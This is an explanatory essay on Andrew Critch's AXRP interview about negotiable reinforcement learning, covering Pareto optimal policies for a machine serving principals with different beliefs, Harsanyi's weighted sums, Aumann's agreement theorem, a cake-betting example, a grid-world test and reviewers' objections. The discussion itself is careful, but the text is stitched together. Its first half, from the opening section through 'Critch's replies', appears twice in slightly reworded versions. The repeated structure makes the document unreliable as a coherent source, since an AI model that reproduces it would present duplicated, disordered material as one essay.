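# Andrew Critch's AXRP interview on negotiable reinforcement learning and AI that serves several principals

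## The interview and its question: how can people who disagree share one machine?

Negotiable reinforcement learning (NRL) is a mathematical framework for a machine that acts for several people at once who differ in what they want and what they believe. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a machine learns from rewards which actions to take over a long run of decisions. The rewards usually come from one source. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and asked what changes when the machine serves two or more people who expect different things to happen.

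Their paper is the subject of the third episode of the podcast AXRP, released on 11 December 2020. The host, Daniel Filan, interviewed Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch had earlier been an algorithmic trader and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said he wrote the paper partly to answer a mathematical question and partly to draw attention to an area he thought was neglected.

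A principal is a person, company or state on whose behalf the machine acts. A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations and actions. Before the machine runs, each principal can judge a policy by their own beliefs and tastes. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if, on those judgments, no other policy is better for one principal and worse for none. By Critch's theorem, when the principals' beliefs differ, a machine following such a policy must over time give more weight to the principals whose beliefs better predicted what it observed. Critch presents this as a consequence of Pareto optimality and does not recommend it, telling Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things."

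### Why share a machine at all

Critch gave two reasons for wanting people with different beliefs to share control of powerful AI. He thinks sharing is fairer, and people who share the AI don't have to fight over it, which matters a good deal if it is powerful enough to be worth a war.

The second reason dominates the papers. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations deciding whether to jointly deploy one extremely powerful AI system. His domestic example is a couple buying a household robot. If the two nations can't agree on a policy, they may each build their own system, in a race that leaves both with less time to check that their systems are safe. Whose values the joint system should serve is then moot, because it never gets built. So Critch wants to know what makes a shared machine attractive enough for people to agree to it.

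In a negotiation, a party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) is what it gets if the talks fail. On the day of the interview, Critch's BATNA was to get some writing done, and Filan's was perhaps to interview somebody else. Each agreed to the podcast because he preferred it to his alternative. Critch treats a BATNA as a random variable because neither side knows exactly where the other's lies. Suppose a draft plan is worth 4 to Bob, and as far as Alice can tell, his BATNA is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The probability that Bob signs is then 40%. If somebody finds a change that makes the plan worth 6 to Bob and leaves Alice no worse off, the probability rises to 60%. Leaving the plan at 4 adds to the risk that Bob walks out and benefits nobody.

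This is a good argument against wasteful plans, because for any wasteful plan there is another that every party is at least as likely to accept. But it doesn't follow that people will accept every Pareto optimal plan. A plan that gives everything to Alice can be Pareto optimal, and Bob will probably leave. Critch seems to agree. In the interview he described Pareto optimality as subservient to the aim of getting the parties to cooperate.

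### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The economist John Harsanyi had already given a famous answer to the question of how one decision-maker can serve several people. Write each person's preferences as a utility function, a number for how good each outcome is for that person. Harsanyi's theorem recommends giving each person a fixed weight and maximizing the weighted sum, which for two people is

w1·U1 + w2·U2

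Critch called the theorem brilliant because a great many reasonable-looking ways of combining preferences turn out to be equivalent to a weighted sum. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive a version for machines that act over time. If two principals hold the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the expected value of this sum for some pair of fixed, nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Setting one weight determines the other, so the principals have only one number to bargain over.

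Their running example is a cake. Alice and Bob each get utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. The machine can give the cake to either of them or split it in half. With weights of one half each, splitting scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the machine splits it. It keeps splitting until one principal's weight passes two thirds. Then 30 times that weight exceeds 20, so that principal gets the whole cake.

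Now suppose the cake is either red or green, neither of them cares which, and both think red is 90% likely. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, Alice expects 27 and Bob 3. If the machine instead ignores the colour, gives Alice the whole cake with probability 70% and otherwise splits it, Alice still expects 27, but Bob expects 6. As long as the two agree about the odds, tying the division to the colour gives them nothing that a plain lottery couldn't.

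All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the odds. Critch complained that in Harsanyi's theorem nobody states this assumption, and everyone is treated as having access to the facts. Real principals have only beliefs. Desai and colleagues explain that fixed weights fail when those beliefs differ, because each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs before the machine has done anything. A policy that favours one or the other depending on what the machine observes can therefore look good to both.

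### Should they still be disagreeing?

Filan first challenged the set-up, in which two people keep disagreeing. "Isn't that crazy?" he asked. A line of work starting with the mathematician Robert Aumann holds that lasting disagreement between people who can talk to each other is irrational. If sensible principals would talk until their beliefs matched, Harsanyi's fixed weights would be enough, and there would be little for Critch's theorem to describe.

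Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people, Alice and Bob, must assign an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Their prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before either had any private information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof starts with the set of all situations that are still possible given their common knowledge. Alice's private information divides that set into pieces, and since her probability is common knowledge, it is the same in every piece. It must therefore also be the probability of the event over the whole set. The same is true of Bob's probability, and with a common prior the event has only one probability over the whole set, so his and Alice's must be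 equal.

The second condition is stronger than it sounds, as a small example from Aumann shows when restated with cards. Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Alice puts the probability at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. They can still differ because Bob can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Alice would not know his probability. Bob then announces 1/3, so everyone knows the card isn't the 4. Alice announces that she is still at 1/2, so Bob knows it isn't the 3 either, since with the 3 she would have dropped to 0. Bob moves to 1/2 and now agrees with Alice.

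John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that with finitely many possible states, such an exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) places this result at the start of a long literature. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later bounded the number of messages. As *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) states the bound, two parties with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however many states there are. So when people share a prior, the amount of talking required is not obviously what keeps them from agreeing.

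Filan also named two follow-up papers. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed the literature and found that the result still holds when most of Aumann's assumptions are loosened. It holds roughly for people who are only fairly sure of what the other thinks, and for some reasoners who fall short of the Bayesian ideal of changing beliefs only by the rules of probability as information comes in. It does not hold when people have different priors. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most real disagreement comes from each person's built-in belief that he reasons better than others, and they call such disagreement dishonest because people condemn the same belief in others.

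Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, then went after differing priors directly. His idea is that a prior has a cause, and that you should be able to hold beliefs about that cause. He gives each agent a "pre-prior", which covers both events in the world and the question of who ends up with which prior. He then requires that when an agent conditions this pre-prior on the actual assignment of priors, the result is the agent's actual prior:

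qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here qᵢ is agent i's pre-prior, the p's are the priors the agents received, and E is any event. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister didn't. Under the ordinary rules of inheritance, she could as easily have got the gene instead of you, and the swap would have made no difference to how well things turn out. Hanson's condition then requires you and your sister to have the same prior about how well things will turn out. To keep a different prior, you have to believe that the process that produced yours tracked the truth in a way that the process that produced hers did not.

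### Critch's replies

Critch thinks Aumann's line of work is important, but he rejects both conditions as descriptions of people. He thinks the real world scores about .3, not .99, where the theorem requires a 1.

On the common prior, Critch argued that any sensible notion of a person's prior makes it something the person had before meeting many other people. People differ in their genes and culture, and even an educated adult may never have dealt with educated adults from elsewhere. Hanson says these same causes cannot justify a difference in priors, but he is arguing about what priors a rational person may have, while Critch is arguing about what priors people do have. They hardly disagree on the second question. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson wrote that people visibly go on disagreeing, in the laboratory and outside it, in ways that Bayesians with common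 priors would not. It is also unsettled whether a rational person must meet Hanson's condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post about the paper, describes the argument as interesting and "not clearly right".

Part of Critch's argument is mistaken. He counts education among the things that give people different priors, but in Aumann's framework education is information, and conversation is supposed to remove differences in information.

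Filan found the reply on common knowledge more surprising, since people often seem to know that they disagree. Critch doubted that they do. Two people might argue about whether the public should have privacy from AI systems. After discussing what "privacy" and "should" mean, they narrow the dispute to whether people will end up distressed without this kind of privacy. One says yes, the other says no, and they go home. But one of them may count a slight sweat and a racing mind as distress, and the other may not. In Critch's experience, when a disagreement seems to persist, talking longer always reveals some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information, and until then both people were deluded about what they disagreed on.

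Misunderstood words can certainly do this. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) proved that people who interpret a statement differently can agree to disagree even with a common prior. It also proved that the disagreement is limited. If the two interpretations differ only in situations with a total probability of at most 5%, then two people who know that the word is ambiguous cannot have it as common belief that their probabilities differ by more than five percentage points. Cowen and Hanson make much the same point about small doubts over language. So "distress" can account for a wide gap only if the two people mean very different things by it. That may well be common, and Critch's .3 suggests he thinks so, but the figure is an impression and he offered no measurement. If more talk always uncovers a misunderstanding or a missing piece of information, as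 he effectively concedes in his remark about talking longer, then a fair amount of disagreement is the kind that Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect talk to resolve.

A more awkward problem didn't come up in the interview. Both 2017 papers, Critch's and Critch and Russell's, assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the machine, and both call this assumption "critical". They need it because bargaining is itself a source of evidence. If Bob's stubbornness makes Alice reconsider, the beliefs used in the calculation are out of date before anyone signs. The algebra works for any fixed pair of beliefs, and the assumption keeps them fixed. So Critch can't comfortably defend his set-up against Aumann by saying that common knowledge of a disagreement hardly ever happens, because his own model starts from it. A footnote in each paper eases the problem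 a little by allowing any "persistent disagreement" that the machine has no way to mediate. Still, I think his defence has to rely mostly on the reply about priors.

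## The interview and its question: how can people who disagree share one machine?

Negotiable reinforcement learning (NRL) is a mathematical framework for a machine that acts for several people who differ in both what they want and what they believe. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a machine learns from rewards which actions to take over a long run of decisions. The rewards usually come from one source. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and asked what changes when the machine serves two or more people who expect different things to happen.

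The third episode of the podcast AXRP, released on 11 December 2020, is about a paper on negotiable reinforcement learning that Andrew Critch co-wrote. The host, Daniel Filan, interviewed Critch, who was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and had earlier been an algorithmic trader and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critch said he wrote the paper partly to answer a mathematical question and partly to draw attention to an area he thought was neglected.

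A principal is a person, company or state on whose behalf the machine acts. A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action, or its odds of each action, for every history of observations and actions. Before the machine runs, each principal can judge a policy by their own beliefs and tastes. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if, on those judgments, no other policy is better for one principal and worse for none. Critch's theorem is that, when the principals' beliefs differ, a machine following such a policy must over time give more weight to the principals whose beliefs better predicted what it observed. He presents this as a consequence of Pareto optimality but does not recommend it, telling Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things."

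### Why share a machine at all

Critch gave two reasons for wanting people with different beliefs to share control of powerful AI. He thinks sharing is fairer, and that people who share control don't have to fight over it, which matters if the AI is powerful enough that they might go to war for it.

The second reason is the main one in the papers. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations deciding whether to jointly deploy one extremely powerful AI system. (His domestic example is a couple buying a household robot.) If the nations can't agree on a policy, each may build its own system, in a race that leaves both less time to check that their systems are safe. The question of whose values the joint system should serve is then moot, because the joint system is never built. So Critch asks what makes a shared machine attractive enough for people to agree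 to it.

A party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) is what it gets if the talks fail. On the day of the interview, Critch's BATNA was to get some writing done, and Filan's was perhaps to interview somebody else. Each agreed to the podcast because he preferred it to his alternative. Neither side in a negotiation knows the other's BATNA exactly, so Critch treats it as a random variable. Suppose a draft plan is worth 4 to Bob, and Alice knows only that his BATNA is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The probability that Bob signs is 40%. If somebody finds a change that makes the plan worth 6 to Bob without making it worse for Alice, the probability rises to 60%. Leaving the plan at 4 means a higher risk that Bob walks out, with no benefit to anyone.

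This is a good but fairly narrow argument against wasteful plans. For any wasteful plan, there is another that every party is at least as likely to accept, but that doesn't mean people will accept every Pareto optimal plan. A plan that gives everything to Alice can be Pareto optimal, and Bob will probably leave. Critch seems to agree, since in the interview he described Pareto optimality as subservient to the aim of getting the parties to cooperate.

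### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The economist John Harsanyi had already given a famous answer to the question of how one decision-maker can serve several people. Write each person's preferences as a utility function, a number for how good each outcome is for that person. Then give each person a fixed weight and maximize the weighted sum, which for two people is

w1·U1 + w2·U2

Critch called Harsanyi's theorem brilliant because many reasonable-looking ways of combining preferences turn out to be equivalent to this weighted sum. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell derive a version for machines that act over time. If two principals hold the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the expected value of the sum for some pair of fixed, nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Since one weight determines the other, the principals have only one number to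 bargain over.

The running example is a cake. Alice gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole, and so does Bob. The machine can give the cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it. With weights of one half each, splitting scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the machine splits it. If one principal's weight rises above two thirds, the machine gives that principal the whole cake, because 30 times the weight is then more than 20.

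Now suppose the cake is either red or green, neither of them cares which, and both think it is 90% likely to be red. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, Alice can expect 27 and Bob 3. A machine that ignores the colour, and gives Alice the whole cake with probability 70% and otherwise splits it, also gives Alice an expected 27, but it gives Bob 6. As long as the two agree about the odds, tying the division to the colour gains them nothing over a plain lottery.

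All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the odds. Critch complained that nobody states this assumption in Harsanyi's theorem, which treats the facts as available to everyone, when real principals have only their beliefs. Desai and colleagues explain that fixed weights fail when those beliefs differ, because each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs before the machine has done anything. A policy that favours one or the other depending on what the machine sees can therefore look good to both.

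### Should they still be disagreeing?

Filan first challenged the assumption that the principals would keep disagreeing. According to a line of work that began with the mathematician Robert Aumann, lasting disagreement is irrational between people who can talk to each other. "Isn't that crazy?" Filan asked about two people who disagree in this way. If sensible principals would talk until their beliefs matched, Harsanyi's fixed weights would be enough, and Critch's theorem would have few cases to describe.

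Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people, Alice and Bob, must assign an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before having any private information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The short proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge. Alice's private information divides this set into pieces. Her probability for the event is common knowledge, so it is the same in every piece and must also be the event's probability over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Bob's probability. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so their probabilities must be equal.

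The second condition is stronger than it sounds, as a small example from Aumann shows when restated with cards. Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Alice puts the probability at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They can still disagree because Bob can't rule out the 3, and if it were the 3, Alice would not know his number. Bob then announces 1/3, so everyone knows the card isn't the 4. Alice announces that she is still at 1/2. She would have dropped to 0 if the card were the 3, so Bob rules that out too and moves to 1/2, in agreement with Alice.

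John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many possible states, a result that *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) summarizes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later bounded the number of messages. As stated in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), his bound is on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for two parties with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of states. So if the parties share a prior, the amount of communication required is not obviously the obstacle to agreement.

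Filan also named two follow-up papers. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson reviewed the literature and found that Aumann's result survives when most of his assumptions are loosened. It holds roughly for people who are only fairly sure what the other thinks, and for some reasoners who fall short of the Bayesian ideal (a Bayesian changes beliefs only by the rules of probability, as information comes in). It does not hold when people have different priors. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most real disagreement comes from each person's built-in belief that he reasons better than other people, and they call such disagreement dishonest because people condemn that same belief in others.

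Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, then went after differing priors directly. His idea is that a prior has a cause, and that you should be able to hold beliefs about that cause. He gives each agent a "pre-prior", which covers both events in the world and the question of who ends up with which prior. He then requires that when an agent conditions this pre-prior on the actual assignment of priors, the result is the agent's actual prior:

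qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here qᵢ is agent i's pre-prior, the p's are the priors the agents received, and E is any event. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister didn't. Under the ordinary rules of inheritance, she could just as easily have inherited it instead of you, and the swap wouldn't have changed how well things turn out. Hanson's condition then requires you and your sister to have the same prior about how well things will turn out. To keep a different prior, you have to believe that the process that produced yours tracked the truth in a way that the process that produced hers did not.

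### Critch's replies

Critch thinks Aumann's line of work is important, but he thinks neither condition describes real people. Where the theorem requires a 1, he thinks the real world scores about .3.

Critch argued that, under any sensible notion of a prior, a person had theirs before meeting many other people. People differ in their genes and culture, and even an educated adult may never have dealt with educated adults from elsewhere. Hanson thinks these causes cannot justify different priors, but he is arguing about what priors a rational person may have. Critch is describing the priors people do have, and Hanson hardly disagrees with him about those. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson wrote that people visibly keep disagreeing, in the laboratory and outside it, in ways that Bayesians with common priors would not. Whether a rational person must meet Hanson's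 condition also remains open. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post about the paper, describes the argument as interesting but "not clearly right".

Aumann took the case for equal priors from Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Harsanyi's argument also defends an implicit assumption in his other theorem. Aumann remarked that his own result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

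Part of Critch's case is flawed. He counts education as a source of different priors, but in Aumann's framework education is information, and conversation ought to remove differences in information.

Filan had heard the objection about priors before, so he asked about common knowledge. He pointed out that people often seem to know that they disagree. Critch doubted that they do. His example was two people arguing about whether the public should have privacy from AI systems. They discuss what "privacy" and "should" mean until they reach a prediction that people will end up distressed without this kind of privacy. One person believes it, the other doesn't, and they end the conversation there. But one of them may count a slight sweat and a racing mind as distress, and the other may not. In Critch's experience, when a disagreement seems to persist, talking longer always reveals some confusion,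 miscommunication or difference in information, and until then both people were wrong about what they disagreed on.

*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) proves that people who interpret a statement differently can agree to disagree even with a common prior. It also proves a limit. If the two interpretations differ only in situations with a total probability of at most 5%, then two people who know that the word is ambiguous cannot have common belief that their probabilities differ by more than five percentage points. Cowen and Hanson make much the same point about small doubts over language. So "distress" can account for a wide gap only if the two people mean very different things by it. That may well be common, and judging by his .3, Critch seems to think so, but he was giving an impression and offered no measurement. His remark about talking longer is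 also a partial concession, because if more talk always uncovers a misunderstanding or missing information, then a fair amount of disagreement is the kind that talk should resolve if Aumann is right.

A more awkward problem didn't come up in the interview. Both of the 2017 papers assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the machine. Critch calls this assumption "critical" both in his own paper and in the one with Russell. It is needed because bargaining is itself a source of evidence. If Bob's stubbornness makes Alice reconsider, the beliefs used in the calculation are out of date before anyone signs. The algebra works for any fixed pair of beliefs, and the assumption keeps them fixed. But because his model starts from common knowledge of a disagreement, Critch can't comfortably defend it against Aumann by denying that people ever quite reach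 such knowledge. A footnote in each paper eases this problem a little by allowing any "persistent disagreement" that the machine has no way to mediate, but he still has to rely mostly on the reply about priors.

Filan challenged that reply. He thinks of a prior as whatever rule a person uses today to get from past experience to beliefs, and such a rule can improve. He supposed that he once didn't know modus ponens (the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q") and later learned it. Two people from different cultures might likewise reason their way towards a shared prior by some means other than Bayesian updating. Critch agreed that people can do this, but said that somebody who revises a prior by thinking is changing which Bayesian agent they are, and isn't being a Bayesian agent in that moment. He added that no physical being is a Bayesian agent, since that would take infinite computation.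 He called it a major shortcoming of NRL that a principal's beliefs change only when new observations come in.

That concession weakens the case for applying Aumann's theorem to real people, but doesn't eliminate it, because Cowen and Hanson report a similar result for "Bayesian wannabes" with limited computing power. It weakens Critch's own model at least as much. If Alice can change her mind next year just by thinking harder, a policy she agreed to based on today's beliefs may later look bad to her even if the machine has observed nothing surprising.

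Critch's answer is good enough for his purposes. Critch and Russell use the word "prior" for the beliefs that principals hold when they create the machine, which come much later in life than the priors in Aumann's theorem. Those beliefs can differ because the principals started from different places, or because they haven't finished talking. In the second case they would often do well to keep talking, and Critch and Russell suggest future work on helping principals share information, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to the weights. Critch hasn't shown that it is reasonable for a disagreement to last, but his theorem doesn't require this. Two governments whose beliefs differ for bad reasons can still sign a contract for one machine, and each will judge that contract by the beliefs it actually has.

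## 2017 and 2018: the theorem, its proof and its test

Critch wrote the first paper on the theorem alone, in January 2017. He published a second version with Russell in November 2017, and Desai joined them for the 2018 conference paper, which adds an experiment. Critch told Filan that the result is "just linear algebra" and that the only special thing about it was bothering to think about it. He guessed that people who study step-by-step decisions and people who study disagreement had rarely worked on each other's problems, though economists had reached the same formula earlier.

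The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, had a practical interest in the result because AI developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the result, suggests that formal ways of resolving such disagreements could give developers more reason to collaborate and less to race.

### One machine, two models of the world

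Each principal's view of the machine's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete observations. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions the machine can take, the observations it can receive and the number of steps. It also gives the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of each observation in each state, and a utility for every complete sequence of states.

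Alice has one POMDP and Bob has another. The two must have the same actions, observations and number of steps so that a single policy can run in both. Everything else may differ, including which states the world can be in. Every policy therefore has two scores, Alice's expected utility according to her POMDP and Bob's according to his.

### The proof

Before it starts, the machine can toss a coin to choose between any two policies, then follow the chosen one for good. Alice's score for this mixture is the average of her scores for the two policies, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and the same goes for Bob. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's score on one axis and Bob's on the other. By varying the coin's probabilities, the machine can reach every point on the line segment between two attainable points, so the attainable points fill a convex polygon.

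A Pareto optimal policy lies on the part of the polygon's boundary where neither score can rise unless the other falls. Through any such point runs a straight line with the whole polygon on one side of it. The slope of that line gives a pair of nonnegative weights, and the policy maximizes

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

where E1 is an expectation by Alice's beliefs and E2 an expectation by Bob's.

The papers also state the converse, that any policy maximizing such a sum is Pareto optimal. Whether this is true depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. Critch and, later, Desai and colleagues count a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, and the converse holds under that definition. Critch and Russell use the stricter definition, under which no other policy may be better for one principal and worse for neither. The converse then fails if a weight is zero.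 Suppose Bob's weight is zero and there is a cake that Alice doesn't want. A machine that throws the cake away still maximizes the sum, although giving it to Bob would help him without hurting Alice. This small error doesn't affect the claim that Pareto optimality forces the weights to shift.

So far the weights are fixed, and the sum ranks whole policies before anything has happened. To find out what the machine does at a particular moment, Critch combines the two POMDPs into one that begins with the toss of a weighted coin. With probability w1 the world then runs as Alice expects and the machine earns Alice's utility, and with probability w2 it runs as Bob expects and the machine earns Bob's. The machine never sees the coin. Its expected payoff is the weighted sum above, so a policy that is Pareto optimal for the two principals is an optimal policy for the combined POMDP.

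The last step is Bayes' rule. In a single POMDP, an optimal policy chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given what the machine has seen, and ignores histories that didn't happen. The coin is hidden, but the observations are evidence about it. If the machine sees things that Alice thought likely and Bob thought unlikely, the coin probably fell Alice's way. After observations o and past actions a, the machine therefore picks the action that maximizes

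w1·P1(o | do(a))·E1[U1 | o, a] + w2·P2(o | do(a))·E2[U2 | o, a]

P1(o | do(a)) is the probability of those observations under Alice's beliefs, given those actions. The "do" means that the machine doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence about the coin. A principal's running weight is thus the starting weight multiplied by this probability, which measures how well that principal's beliefs predicted the observations. (A Pareto optimal policy has to follow this rule only in histories it can reach, since what it would do after an action it never takes makes no difference to anyone.) If Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, P1 and P2 are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

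The formula also has the machine use Alice's beliefs to estimate what an action will do for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate what it will do for Bob. The machine never combines the two sets of beliefs into a compromise forecast.

Critch calls the coin a fiction. It links two questions that most philosophers keep separate, how the world works and whose values are right, so the machine behaves as if it could discover the correct utility function by observing the world. He suggests that something similar may happen in people. Someone torn between several outlooks who shifts between them in this way might feel that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

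### The bet on the cake

In the papers' version of the cake example, Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red, and Bob thinks it is 90% likely to be green. As before, a whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. If the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 90% of 30, which is 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

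The formula produces this bet from equal starting weights. After a red cake, Alice's running weight is 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1. Her share of the total weight is then 90%, well above the two thirds at which the machine stops splitting the cake, so she gets all of it. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet, so in this example the principals would gain nothing by haggling over weights within that range.

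No fixed weights produce the bet. With fixed weights, the machine treats red and green cakes alike unless Alice's weight is exactly one third or two thirds. At one third, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose by colour, but Alice would still never get more than half. At two thirds, the roles are reversed, and Bob would never get more than half.

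One cake makes for a dramatic bet because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly. Over a long run of observations, much smaller disagreements have the same effect. Suppose the machine sees a new cake every day, Alice always gives red 60%, and Bob always gives it 50%. Each red day multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each green day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If 60 of the first 100 days are red, equal starting weights have become

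1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

to 1 in Alice's favour. After 1,000 days at the same rate, the ratio is more than 500 million to 1, and the machine is working for Alice.

Bob falls so far behind largely because he never revises his forecast. If he had started by treating every long-run share of red days as equally likely and updated his forecast as the days went by, he would be behind by about 8 to 1 after 100 days, slightly worse than with his fixed forecast, but by only about 26 to 1 after 1,000. Principals whose beliefs leave no room for learning therefore fare worst under the theorem.

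### The grid-world experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple program in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid towards a goal. Their version has two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent is always given its position but isn't told whether the ice is slippery. It computes a policy in advance for every mixture of the two possibilities.

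In the first run, moves always succeed. The machine heads for goal 2 in the top right corner, but each successful move lowers Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's. After eight in a row, the machine turns downwards and goes to goal 1. Principal 1 gave those eight successes probability 1 and Principal 2 gave them 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's has grown roughly sixfold. In the second run, the ice is slippery and the machine slips on its first move. Principal 1 had given slipping a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight drops to zero. It stays there because the rule only multiplies weights.

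The researchers also wanted to know when a losing principal might be tempted to quit. At each point along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations based on the loser's beliefs and averaged the reward. Principal 2 remains optimistic until the machine turns away from goal 2, when its expected reward falls sharply. Principal 1 loses hope after the first slip. This matters because Critch and Russell had hoped that openly settling bets would make contracts more attractive, provided the parties would still honour them after losing. The simulations show when the temptation to quit arises, but not whether a person or government would give in to it.

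The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The theorem is already proved, so it doesn't need confirming on a grid, and two runs mainly show that the software works as intended.

### What the reviewers thought

The conference published three reviews of Desai and colleagues' paper. One reviewer called it, in some sense, "conceptually genius" but thought it rested on "pretty heavy assumptions". Real people, this reviewer wrote, often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them, and they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the machine to use. Another wanted more experiments and a more significant application. The third objected that the work is not reinforcement learning, because the machine starts with complete models and calculates its actions from them instead of learning from rewards received in trials. The objection is fair, and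 "negotiable planning" would have been a more accurate name.

The third reviewer also saw an unexpected advantage. Because the machine favours whoever predicts best, principals have a reason to give it a model that explains reality well, which the reviewer said "eliminates the problem of cheating".

The cake example shows that Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs. The starting weights are again equal and Bob reports honestly, but Alice says that red and green are equally likely, although she still believes that red is 90% likely. If the cake is red, the weights are 0.5 to 0.1 in her favour and she gets all of it, as before. If it is green, they are 0.9 to 0.5 in Bob's favour. That gives him about 64% of the weight, just short of the two thirds he needs to get the whole cake, so the machine splits it. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 90% of 30 plus 10% of 20, which is 29, instead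 of the 27 she would expect from reporting honestly. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from always splitting the cake.

Bob can play the same trick. These are the expected utilities, each by the principal's true beliefs:

| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports honestly** | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice reports 50/50** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

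This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hiding the disagreement, whatever the other does, but if both hide it, the machine has no basis for a bet and they split the cake as before.

The reviewer's idea has some merit. If Alice cared only about the expected logarithm of her weight, she would do best to report honestly, because the logarithm of a forecast's probability is a proper scoring rule, one that gives an honest forecast the best expected score. Results are mixed in research on combining forecasts from experts who want influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that under standard weighting rules such experts have no reason to misreport if the rule penalizes squared errors, but sometimes do if it penalizes absolute errors. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives examples of experts gaining influence by misreporting under standard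 multiplicative rules, and constructs alternatives that reward honesty. But those experts want only influence, whereas Alice wants cake, and she can get more of it by reporting 50/50. She loses some weight if the cake is red, but still gets the whole cake, and she gains enough weight if it is green to get half.

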